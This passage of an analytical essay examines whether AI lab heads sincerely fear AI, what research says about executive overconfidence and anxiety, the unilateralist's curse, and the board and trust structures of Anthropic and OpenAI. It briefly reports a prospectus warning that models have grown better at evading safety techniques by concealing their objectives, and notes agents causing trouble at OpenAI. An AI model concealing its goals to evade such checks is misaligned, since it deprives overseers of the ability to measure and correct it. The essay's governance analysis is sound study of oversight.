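
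Amodei also believes that Anthropic can make the whole industry safer through what he calls a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and competitors copy them. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in it. If the risk of disaster were 15% if Anthropic led and 20% if it did not take part (both figures are invented), taking part would look like a duty. But Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. If Anthropic's extra speed added six points to the 15%, the risk would be 21% and the argument would fail. Nobody can measure either effect precisely, so a sincere person could easily reach the answer that suits him.

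The history is evidence against the purely cynical view. Altman wrote about AI's threat to humanity in 2015, and Amodei was working on its risks by 2016, years before ChatGPT or Claude existed. The timing of the September essay is harder to interpret. It appeared about six weeks before Anthropic published the prospectus for its flotation, and Alberto mentions readers who took it for a marketing ploy. But it also appeared about two weeks after the detailed reports on the Hugging Face incident, so fear might have prompted it.

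### Who would gain from the rules?

Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he thinks that it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. He also argues that all of the proposals benefit Anthropic, because they would have the government require practices that the company has already adopted, which would mostly cost its competitors money. Karpf would prefer regulators to write the rules themselves and hold companies liable for harm.

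Hindustan Times notes that others see the calls for regulation as an attempt to hold back open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in favour of the closed models that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. The Indian Express reports that the investor David Sacks also questioned Amodei's motives after the September essay.

But a company can gain from a good rule, so the benefit to Anthropic doesn't show that it is insincere. Support for rules that hurt Anthropic would be stronger evidence of sincerity. In November, as part of a draft for legislation, Amodei proposed a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. This would restrict Anthropic's own research, but it would restrict everyone else's too, and a limit that applies to everyone can help whoever is already ahead.

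Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown, according to a programme on TVW, a public affairs broadcaster. He argued that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will come to mediate all the information people receive. Sceptics commonly worry that talk of doomsday distracts from more immediate harms and leads to rules that favour the largest companies, according to the same programme.

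LeCun's view bears more on whether the leaders are right than on whether they are sincere, since people can sincerely fear something that will never happen. TVW also quotes Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to go "catastrophically wrong". If Scher is right, the leaders are probably not frightened enough. Altman and Amodei have expressed a fear close to LeCun's own, that too few people will hold power, but they disagree with him about whether stricter rules for labs would ease or worsen that problem.

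### The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, is useful evidence of sincerity because the company wrote it for investors, who might be put off by warnings of catastrophe. In it, Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Nolan also reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

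The prospectus also warns that a misbehaving model could undermine Anthropic's code and research, including safety research, because Claude writes a large and growing share of the code and does more and more of the research. Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. The prospectus adds that the whole insurance industry may not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic accident, and that capabilities may advance faster than Anthropic can develop and test the matching safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

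The section on risks is 69,800 words long, according to Mills, compared with 15,600 for the equivalent section of Meta's filing. It takes up 93 of the document's 335 pages, while SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI business, used 38 pages out of more than 250, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Length alone is weak evidence of fear, because American law lets investors sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus, so lawyers have good reason to include too much. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

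In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the document makes the danger sound too small. He complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary technical ones. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and that it also understated its willingness to pay for safety. The wording gives him some support. In a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, the company says that advanced AI could pose existential risks "if not developed and deployed responsibly", which sounds much less alarming than a chance of up to one in four.

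If Mowshowitz is right, the prospectus is evidence against the view that Anthropic uses fear as advertising, because a company that did so would be unlikely to tone down its warnings for the people buying its shares. It is weaker evidence against the suspicion that the warnings are a bid for regulation, since the company could frighten lawmakers in September and still reassure investors in October.

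Mowshowitz also finds that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that the company says it will lose to its rivals without it. This is hard to reconcile with the September essay, where Amodei said labs should pursue it very carefully or perhaps not at all. Both statements can be sincere if Amodei wants a limit on everyone and fears being the only one to accept it. In that case, his company is asking investors to fund what he says worries him most. David Hsu of the Wharton School made a similar point to CBS News, calling it a governance issue as well as a technology risk.

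### What has the fear cost them?

Insincere leaders can say they are anxious as easily as sincere ones can, so a leader's actions are better evidence of sincerity, and actions that require a sacrifice are the best evidence. An action that almost any leader would take proves little. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose an observer thinks a leader is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If 90% of sincere leaders would invite evaluators in, but so would 75% of insincere ones for the good publicity, an invitation raises the probability of sincerity only from 50% to about 55%. If 40% of sincere leaders and 10% of insincere ones would give up a valuable contract, giving one up raises the probability from 50% to 80%.

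Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War later designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic is fighting the designation in court and is warning investors that the dispute could harm it significantly. This is good evidence that Amodei will lose business over a principle. But that principle concerned what people might do with Claude, and he could hold it without fearing that Claude would escape human control.

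The record on loss of control itself is more mixed. Embedded evaluators reduce a lab's privacy but don't slow it down. Karpf points out that Amodei went ahead with the flotation. The money also pays for safety research, though, and, on Amodei's theory, for a lead that lets Anthropic influence others. In the November sequel he says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission, but outsiders can't easily check how much. Two days after the prospectus appeared, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. A month later it did postpone its next model on its own, which is evidence against his conclusion and evidence that the fear is real. It would have been stronger evidence if the postponement had come before the flotation instead of eleven days after. OpenAI has also paused some training and shelved a planned release, but only after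 its own agents had caused trouble that it could hardly ignore.

Amodei's fear is most plausibly real, though it also serves the company. He was worried long before it could make him rich, and he has accepted some losses, but he has made the most expensive part of his plan depend on other people. There is less evidence about Altman. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says and that Altman does not, but Altman's early warnings and OpenAI's pauses suggest at least some real concern. Mixed motives are an easy explanation to defend because they fit almost anything a lab head might do. The explanation would be weaker if a lab permanently gave up its place at the frontier, which would suggest fear alone, or if private messages showed its leaders laughing at the dangers they describe in public.

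## Does worry protect a leader from overconfidence?

A leader can be afraid of AI and still be too sure that his lab's tests would catch a dangerous model, or that his rivals would do a worse job, because the fear and the confidence can concern different things. Psychologists and economists have studied overconfidence in executives for decades, and a few researchers have looked at how anxiety affects executives' decisions. None of them tested the heads of AI labs, so their findings apply only by analogy, some more closely than others.

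### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separated three things that earlier researchers had often treated as one. Overestimation means thinking your ability, performance, control or chance of success is greater than it is, as when a student thinks she got five quiz questions right but got only three. Overplacement means rating yourself too high against other people, as the student would if she thought she had the top score when half the class had beaten her. Overprecision means being too sure that your beliefs are accurate.

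A lab head would overestimate his safeguards if he thought they stopped 99% of attacks when they stopped only 90%. He would be overprecise if he put the risk of a disaster between 1% and 3% when the evidence could not rule out 0.1% or 20%. If the heads of five labs each believed their own lab was the most careful, at least four would be wrong, which is overplacement.

People who are overconfident in one way may be underconfident in another. Moore and Healy point out that on hard tasks people tend to overestimate their own performance but think they did worse than others, and that on easy tasks they do the reverse. They attribute this to people knowing only roughly how well they did and even less about how everyone else did. Suppose a student expects to get 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but the quiz is hard and the whole class, including her, gets 2. She suspects it went badly but isn't certain,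 so she guesses 3 for herself. She knows less about how her classmates did, so she stays closer to her original expectation and guesses 4 for them. She has overestimated her score and also ranked herself below people who did no better, and both errors come from limited information rather than vanity.

Keeping a very capable AI system under control is hard, so by this reasoning lab heads should overestimate how well they can do it but doubt that they are better at it than their rivals. Founders may be an exception, because someone who thinks others would do the job better has little reason to start a lab.

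### How researchers score calibration

Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. Researchers can measure it by asking people for a range, such as a lower and an upper figure for the length of the Nile, that they are 90% sure contains the answer. Over many questions, about 90% of a well-calibrated person's ranges should contain the answer. Moore and Healy report that in practice fewer than half of people's ranges do. For yes-or-no questions, researchers take all the answers a person claimed to be, say, 80% sure of and count how many were right.

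Counting alone is easy to cheat. A forecaster could get exactly 80% of his ranges right by making eight of every ten absurdly wide and the other two absurdly narrow. The Brier score, a common alternative for yes-or-no forecasts, is harder to cheat. It is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. A forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true odds. If 80% of a lab's releases go well, a leader who says 95% every time will average 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95², or about 0.18, while one who says 80% will average 0.16.

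Both methods need many forecasts with known outcomes, and a lab head makes only a few major release decisions. If a leader says that each of five releases is 95% likely to go well, and he is right about the odds, there is a 77% chance that all five will. But there is still a 33% chance of that if each release is only 80% likely to go well. A clean record over five releases is therefore weak evidence of good calibration. Nobody will ever be able to score Amodei's estimate that AI has a 10% to 25% chance of destroying humanity.

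Asking a leader "Is this model safe to release?" is also a poor way to test which kind of overconfidence he has. Moore and Healy make this point about quiz questions with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Someone who is too sure of his answer has both overestimated his chance of being right and been too certain of what he knows, so researchers can't separate the two. A lab would learn more by asking its leader to estimate ranges for things it can count, such as how many ways around a safeguard outside testers will find in a month.

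### What researchers found in executives

The largest body of evidence comes from finance chiefs. For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey polled between 2,000 and 3,000 American financial officers every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011, asking them to forecast the coming year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares. Each respondent gave a best guess, a low figure with a 1-in-10 chance that the return would fall below it, and a high figure with a 1-in-10 chance that the return would exceed it. If the officers had judged their uncertainty correctly, the true return would have landed between the low and high figures about 80% of the time. It did so in 36.3% of more than 13,300 forecasts, and in only 59% even in the calmest quarters.

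Those figures are less reliable than the number of forecasts suggests. Usually only 5% to 8% of the officers replied. Everyone who replied in a given quarter was predicting the same return, and ten years contain only about ten separate annual returns, so one crash can make hundreds of forecasts wrong at once. The width of the ranges is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what happened in any particular year. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while a range covering the middle 80% of past annual returns would have been 42.2 points wide.

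*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up that added surveys up to 2017, confirmed the result and found that the officers had done worse since 2011, with only 24% of returns inside their ranges. Ben-David and colleagues also cite a study by Inoue, Kato and Yamasaki, who found similar miscalibration among Japanese chief executives.

The officers in the follow-up predicted an average return of about 5%, almost exactly the market's actual return, so they were not overly optimistic. Their mistake was to be too sure of their forecasts, and a pessimist can make the same mistake. A lab head who puts the risk of catastrophe at a frightening 20%, give or take two points, may still be giving far too narrow a range.

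A sense of danger didn't correct the problem either. When markets were turbulent, the officers lowered the bottom of their ranges, so they evidently saw that things could go badly. But they didn't lower it nearly enough, and returns fell outside their ranges most often in those periods. In the first quarter of 2008, none of the 280 officers surveyed gave a range that included the following year's return.

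Boutros and colleagues tracked officers who answered repeatedly and found that they learned little from being wrong. After a miss, the officers widened their next range by about two points on average, when they needed to widen it by more than twenty. They added three points after a first miss and, by the ninth, none. The officers who started out worst calibrated adjusted least. If lab heads learn the same way, an incident like the Hugging Face breach will reduce their confidence, but not by enough, and the most confident will change least.

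Stock returns are an odd test of a manager, because no finance chief controls them, but Ben-David and colleagues found that finance chiefs who were overprecise about the market were also overprecise about their own firms' projects. Their companies also invested and borrowed more, although the study couldn't establish that overprecision was the cause. Lab heads know far more about AI than finance chiefs know about next year's share prices, but finance chiefs can look up decades of past returns, and there is no comparable record for AI systems more capable than any built before.

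Overestimation is harder to measure in a chief executive, but *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2007) does it by looking at when executives use their stock options. Executives often receive these options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price until a certain date. Because their careers already depend on the company, they should usually cash in profitable options early to spread their risk. Some hold on until the last moment, which suggests that they expect the share price to keep rising. Malmendier and Tate classed these executives as overconfident. The executives typically lost money by waiting, so they were unlikely to be acting on good inside information.

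In a sample of 394 large American firms from 1980 to 1994, overconfident chief executives had 65% higher odds of making an acquisition. If an ordinary chief executive had a 10% chance of buying another company in a given year, an overconfident one would have about a 15.5% chance. Investors also reacted worse to their deals, with the buyer's shares falling by an average of 0.90% in the three days around the announcement, compared with 0.12% for other executives. Malmendier and Tate got similar results when they instead identified overconfident executives by how the business press described them.

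The effect was strongest in companies that could pay for the deal themselves. Malmendier and Tate reason that overconfident executives think outsiders undervalue their companies, so they dislike raising money on outsiders' terms. This part of the analogy with AI labs is weak, because lab heads have raised enormous sums from outsiders. The more general finding, that executives who overrate their abilities take on more and worse projects, seems more likely to apply to lab heads.

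### Power

A sense of power may itself cause overconfidence. *Power and overconfident decision-making* (Fast et al., 2012) reports five experiments. In some, the researchers asked people to recall having power, and in another they assigned people to high-power or low-power roles. People who felt powerful made overconfident decisions and lost money as a result. In an earlier study by Nathanael Fast's team, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2008), people could roll a die themselves or let someone else roll it. Everyone in the high-power group chose to roll it, compared with 58% of the low-power group, although who rolls the die makes no difference to the result.

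These studies involved small stakes and temporary roles, and running a company for years may affect people differently. Fast's team found that people's sense of power, not their mood, connected power to overconfidence. If so, an anxious leader in low spirits could still be overconfident as long as he felt powerful. The sense of control that seems to protect leaders from stress may also make them worse at judging what they can control.

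### What anxiety changes

*Heavy lies the crown?*, by Mannor, Wowak and colleagues (2016), is the most relevant study of executives. The researchers interviewed 84 chief executives and other business leaders (W. P. Carey School of Business, *How anxiety affects CEO decision making*, 2016) and found that those with more job anxiety took fewer strategic risks. Anxious leaders became even more cautious when their companies were in difficulty and were more likely to surround themselves with loyalists, according to the Mendoza School of Business at Notre Dame, where several of the researchers worked.

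Interviews can't establish that the anxiety caused the caution, but experiments suggest that anxiety can make people more cautious. Raghunathan and Pham, in *All Negative Moods Are Not Equal*, gave people choices between gambles and between jobs. Anxious people leaned towards options with low risk and low reward, while sad people leaned towards high risk and high reward.

This is some reason to prefer a worried lab head, but it has two problems. First, it isn't obvious which choice an anxious lab head would regard as safe. Amodei fears building too slowly as well as too quickly. A lab head who most dreads falling behind might speed up out of caution. Ordinary job anxiety could have the same effect, since a chief executive who loses the race may lose his job.

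Worry can also make a leader more cautious without making him better calibrated. For example, a release might have a true 10% risk of serious harm, which an overconfident leader estimates at 1%. If he accepts any risk below 5% when calm but only risks below 2% when worried, he releases the model either way, because worry has lowered his tolerance for risk without correcting his estimate.

*Affect and Overconfidence* (Ifcher and Zarghamee, 2014) tested more directly whether emotions change overconfidence. People answered trivia and maths questions, watched a film clip chosen to put them in a particular mood, and then estimated how well they had done. A cheerful clip made men more overconfident but had no effect on women. Clips meant to make people afraid, angry or sad had no consistent effect. The clips in the second experiment were less successful at producing the intended moods, so the study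 could have missed a real effect of fear. A good mood may therefore make a male leader more overconfident, but these results don't show that fear would make him less so.

An anxious leader might also compensate for his errors by listening to others. Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer's *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (2012) reported eight experiments in which anxious people became less confident in their judgement and more likely to seek and follow advice. They also became worse at telling good advice from bad, and at discounting advice from people with a conflict of interest, as Psych Your Mind's *Jumpy and jonesing for guidance* (2012) explained. This would be a serious weakness in a lab, where many of the chief executive's advisers own shares in the company.

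However, the experiments are hard to rely on. In June 2023 Harvard placed Francesca Gino on leave and asked for the retraction of four other articles she had co-written, because of concerns about data tampering. She denied wrongdoing and sued the university. Several of her co-authors then set up Many Co-Authors, a project to record who had collected and kept the data for each of her papers. For this paper, Brooks and Schweitzer reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for five of the eight experiments, and that they didn't know whether she was involved in the other three. Nobody has shown that these experiments were fraudulent, but neither Brooks nor Schweitzer has the data needed to reproduce any of the published results.

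Mannor's finding about loyalists doesn't depend on Gino's data, and it is worrying by itself. Anxious chief executives who surround themselves with loyalists will hear plenty of advice, but mostly from people inclined to agree with them.

No one knows how much anxiety is best for a leader. Psychologists have long held that people perform best when they are moderately anxious, but Mannor told Notre Dame Business' *Heavy Lies the Crown* that it was hard to prescribe a right amount, because some conditions might suit even a "timid mouse". On this evidence, worry probably makes some leaders more cautious, but the evidence that it makes them better at judging risk is much weaker.

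### Afraid of AI and sure of oneself

Fear can even make a leader more certain that he should be the one to build AI. He might argue that somebody will build it anyway, that it is dangerous, and that he would be more careful than the alternatives. The more dangerous he thinks AI is, the more it matters who builds it, so greater fear gives him a stronger reason to continue. The argument is weakest in its claim that he would be more careful, because overplacement could mislead him about that. For example, Altman may be right about the danger and still be too confident that his own company "will get it right".

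Overprecision can do just as much damage. Suppose a leader believes that by taking part in the race he lowers the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points, and is fairly sure that the true figure lies between three and seven. The finance chiefs' ranges should have been about three times as wide as they were. If the same is true of his, his range should run from a reduction of eleven points to an increase of one, and he can no longer be sure that he isn't making things worse. The leader's numbers are invented, but the argument for joining the race always depends on a small difference between two large and uncertain risks, so modest overprecision can make a doubtful case look solid.

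The way people come to run companies makes this more likely. Ben-David and colleagues cite Goel and Thakor's argument that overconfident managers take big risks and so are either fired or promoted to the top, while more careful managers stay in the middle. Koellinger and Treffers (2015), in *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure*, note that inventors appear to be more overconfident than the general population and often keep spending time and money on an idea after well-founded advice to stop. Founders of AI labs have more in common with inventors than with the finance chiefs of established companies. Many people feared AI in 2015, and those who doubted that they could build it safely presumably didn't start labs.

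### The unilateralist's curse

Even careful leaders can produce a bad result when any one of them can act alone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagined several people who can each do something that would affect everyone. All of them want only what is best for the world, but they judge the consequences separately and imperfectly. If each acts on their own judgement, the action will happen more often than it should, because one overly optimistic person is enough to make it happen.

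The argument resembles the winner's curse, which is the starting point of Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). The bidder who values an item most wins the auction, so the winner has probably paid too much. Schubert (2022) gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example of the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose five labs each have a model that would be dangerous to release, and each lab has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one lab releases a dangerous model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A chief executive who is right nine times out of ten may reasonably think of himself as careful, even though five labs with his error rate create this much risk together. To bring the risk down to 10%, each lab would have to cut its error rate to about 2%.

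Independence is a strong assumption. Labs train their models in similar ways, hire from the same pool of researchers and may rely on the same tests, so they could well make the same mistakes. Suppose that half of each lab's 10% comes from a shared blind spot that misleads all five at once, and the other half is independent.

| How the labs' errors are related | At least one lab wrongly says "safe" | All five wrongly say "safe" |
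|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 0.001% |
| Half from a shared blind spot | about 28% | 5% |
| Identical | 10% | 10% |

Correlated errors make it less likely that some lab will release a dangerous model, because the labs make their mistakes in the same cases instead of in different ones. But they also make second opinions much less useful. If all five labs had to agree before any of them released a model, a dangerous one would get through only once in 100,000 cases with independent errors, but about once in 20 with the shared blind spot. Requiring five leaders to agree is therefore not much safer than relying on one if they all read the same test results in the same way.

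Requiring everyone's agreement can block safe releases too. If each lab also has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, at least one of the five will block a safe model 41% of the time, which matters if defenders need the model to fix security flaws. A majority vote would block a safe model less than 1% of the time, because three or more labs would have to make the same mistake. But it would also let a dangerous model through nearly 1% of the time, compared with once in 100,000 cases under unanimous agreement.

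Schubert also lists gentler remedies, such as talking to the others before acting or deferring to the group's view. A leader could choose to defer on his own. Suppose that a model is as likely to be safe as dangerous, that all five labs examine it, and that each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. If he alone thinks it is safe, the odds are 729 to 1 that he is wrong. In practice, his rivals' judgements are less independent. They also rarely get to examine his model before he releases it, so he usually won't know that he is the only one who thinks it is safe.

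*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice to conform. People who acted without the group's approval have often done much good, and a strict rule of conformity would have stopped them. This is a fair objection to conformity as a general principle. It carries less weight where one mistake could do irreversible harm to everyone, because past defiance brought benefits in a world that survived its mistakes. In their model, Bostrom and colleagues also assume that everyone acts for the common good. Labs have commercial reasons to release new systems, which would tend to raise the chance that one of them goes ahead.

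### Having to justify a decision

Having to explain decisions to someone else, which psychologists call accountability, may correct a leader's judgement where worry doesn't reliably do so, but it often fails to help. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and found that it could reduce people's biases, leave them unchanged or make them worse, depending on the conditions. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" of accountability made people more self-critical.

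Timing is one of those conditions. People think more carefully when they know, before making up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves. If they are asked to explain only after committing to a position, they are more likely to defend it. OpenAI published its reasons for considering Astra safe after it had reached that conclusion. Such a document can be honest and useful to outsiders, but it gives a leader an incentive to find arguments for what he has already decided. He would have more reason to look for flaws if he knew he would face questions while he could still change his mind.

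According to Tetlock, he should also respect the people asking and not know their views. A leader who knows their views can tell them what they want to hear, while one who doesn't has to prepare for objections from every side and may find some of them persuasive. In *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managers, those who had to justify themselves sometimes favoured information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over information that was more accurate. In an advertising agency, for example, the research department might favour numbers and the creative department personal judgement, because that is what their respective supervisors prefer.

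By this standard, shareholders are a poor audience for a lab head because he knows most of them want growth, and loyal subordinates are no better. Outside testers could be more useful if he respects them and has to explain his reasoning to them before he hears their verdict.

The questions should also cover how the leader made his decision, not just how it turned out. This is called process accountability. A leader who accepts a 5% chance of catastrophe will avoid one 19 times out of 20, and each time both he and anyone who judges him by results will conclude that he was right. Someone who examined the process could object before a catastrophe happened, by asking where the 5% came from and what evidence would have changed his mind.

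Most of this research comes from experiments with much less at stake than the release of a frontier model. Like the leaders of AI labs, intelligence analysts make uncertain judgements and seldom get clear feedback. A US National Academies chapter on intelligence analysis warns that accountability is "no panacea" and recommends careful field trials before anyone relies on it. A lab could run a modest trial by having its chief executive write down his estimates and reasons before each major decision, and letting people who don't work for him score them later.

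## Who inside a company can overrule its chief executive?

A chief executive can write down his estimates and explain them to outsiders, but still ignore every objection unless somebody has power over him. In most companies the directors have that power because they hire and dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders elect the directors, so he ultimately answers to whoever controls most of the shareholders' votes. At Meta, the chief executive himself controls most of the votes. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to avoid this by letting a body with a public mission choose all or most of the directors.

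| Lab | Who chooses the directors | Who can dismiss the head of the lab | Who can overrule a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust chooses four of seven, and the founders control the vote on the other three | The board | The board |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation | The company's board | The company's board and the foundation's safety committee |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, among whom Larry Page and Sergey Brin have most of the votes | Google's chief executive | Google's chief executive and Alphabet's board |
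| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who has most of the votes | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through his power over its owner, SpaceX | Musk | Musk |

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

The arrangement described in Anthropic's prospectus took effect when the company went public in November. Anthropic has five classes of common stock and offered only one for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

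- Class A is for the public and carries one vote per share.
- Class N is mainly for business partners and has no vote unless the law requires one.
- Class T is a single share that belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees use it to elect and remove four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).
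- Class F is also a single share. It belongs to Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders set up, and carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the other three directors.
- Class E is for employees other than the co-founders, who can use it to vote only on a few matters.

Holders of the T, F and E shares have no claim on Anthropic's profits. The trust is meant to have five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the trust's chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health.

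If the trustees lose confidence in one of the four directors they chose, they can use the Class T share to remove that director and elect another. Neither Founder LLC nor the public shareholders have a vote on this, so the trustees can replace the director even if every other owner of Anthropic objects.

An election for one of the other three seats works differently. In a hypothetical election with 1,000 votes, Founder LLC has 501 and the Class A shareholders have 499. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how Founder LLC votes, and any four can normally decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If four founders support a candidate and three oppose her, she gets all 501 votes. Even if the three who lost and every public shareholder vote their Class A shares against her, she still wins by 501 to 499.

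The public could decide the result if the founders were evenly split, for example if one had left and the remaining six divided three against three. According to *Anthropic*, Libnanews' account of the final prospectus, Founder LLC's votes would then generally follow the Class A vote, provided enough shareholders took part. If 60% of the Class A votes went against the candidate, 60% of Founder LLC's would too, and she would lose by 600 to 400.

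Amodei therefore can't control the shareholder vote alone. But he needs only three of his co-founders to agree with him, and one co-founder is his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and board chair.

### Could the trust get rid of Amodei?

In 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust still has no direct power to do so. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the board "selects and oversees" the chief executive, so to remove him the trustees would have to persuade the directors they chose or replace them with others willing to do it.

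If the board decides by a simple majority of its seven members, the trust's four directors are just enough to dismiss the chief executive, but all four would have to agree unless one of the other three joined them. If each were 80% likely to vote for dismissal, independently of the others, the chance that all four would do so is only about 41%. The trustees can replace a director who disagrees, but there may not be time if the dispute is about a model that Anthropic is about to release. The directors also have to use their own judgement and owe duties to the whole company, so they aren't simply the trustees' delegates.

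When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same could happen at Anthropic. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken to Anthropic while it was designing its Long-Term Benefit Trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could. She was right at least about the formal powers, because the trust now chooses enough directors to dismiss Anthropic's chief executive.

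### Who can overrule the trust?

Anthropic writes on the cover of its prospectus that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, so there are exceptions. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. On that reading, the employees' Class E shares, which otherwise carry little power, could be decisive in the most serious dispute the company might have. Agreement among four founders may not be enough for the founders to act, though, because Libnanews reports that some decisions inside Founder LLC need more than a simple majority.

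Earlier versions of the structure gave a similar power to investors. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), lawyers who had worked on the trust described a vote by a large majority of stockholders as a check on the trustees. The required majority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a study of the company's charter before the flotation, found that changing the rules on the trust required a vote above a set threshold. As recently as June 2026, Fortune described a Harvard law paper that treated the investors' power to end the arrangement as the key difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. It considered Anthropic's model the better one.

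If Mowshowitz is right, the people who can override the trust are now more likely to care about its mission than investors were. They are also much closer to the chief executive. Amodei would have a vote inside Founder LLC on whether to overrule trustees who had moved against him, and employees own shares whose value might fall if he left. At OpenAI in 2023, staff with valuable equity joined the campaign to bring Altman back. Even if nobody used the override, it could discourage trustees from starting a fight they expect to lose.

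The founders' power can end. Libnanews reports that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further period of 450 days begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without payment. The Class A shareholders would then elect the three ordinary directors, and the trust would keep its four seats. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point, but he thinks it looks like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety.

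Anthropic has also planned a defence against a hostile takeover after the founders' share is gone. According to The Standard, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three years. If the trust had also lost its share, a buyer would need at least two annual elections to replace a majority of the seven directors.

Because the trust can elect most of the board, Anthropic for now counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Such a committee ordinarily has only the powers the full board gives it. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, is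 the lead independent director.

### The duties of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic's directors must balance profit against the company's stated purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. NDTV Profit notes that Anthropic warns investors it may delay or abandon opportunities as a result. At an ordinary company, directors who gave up large profits for the public's sake could expect trouble from their shareholders.

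The duty does more to protect a cautious chief executive than to restrain a reckless one. Under Delaware law, directors meet it if their decision is informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgement would approve it. A board could therefore reasonably decide that releasing a model early served humanity because it would speed up medical research, while another could decide that the same release was too dangerous.

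Few people can enforce the balancing duty either. Shareholders can sue, but in a listed company those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, which is easy for a pension fund to own but hard for most individuals. Members of the public can't sue over the duty, even though the company has to consider their interests. Someone harmed by a model may still have a claim under other laws.

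### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

A public benefit corporation also runs OpenAI's business, but a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls that corporation. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The board can dismiss Altman, and if it refused, the Foundation could replace the board. On paper, this gives the Foundation more power than Anthropic's trust, which chooses only four of seven directors.

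The structure dates from October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Their offices supervise charities, and they wanted the original nonprofit to keep control of the technology it had set out to develop. They allowed the reorganisation on several conditions.

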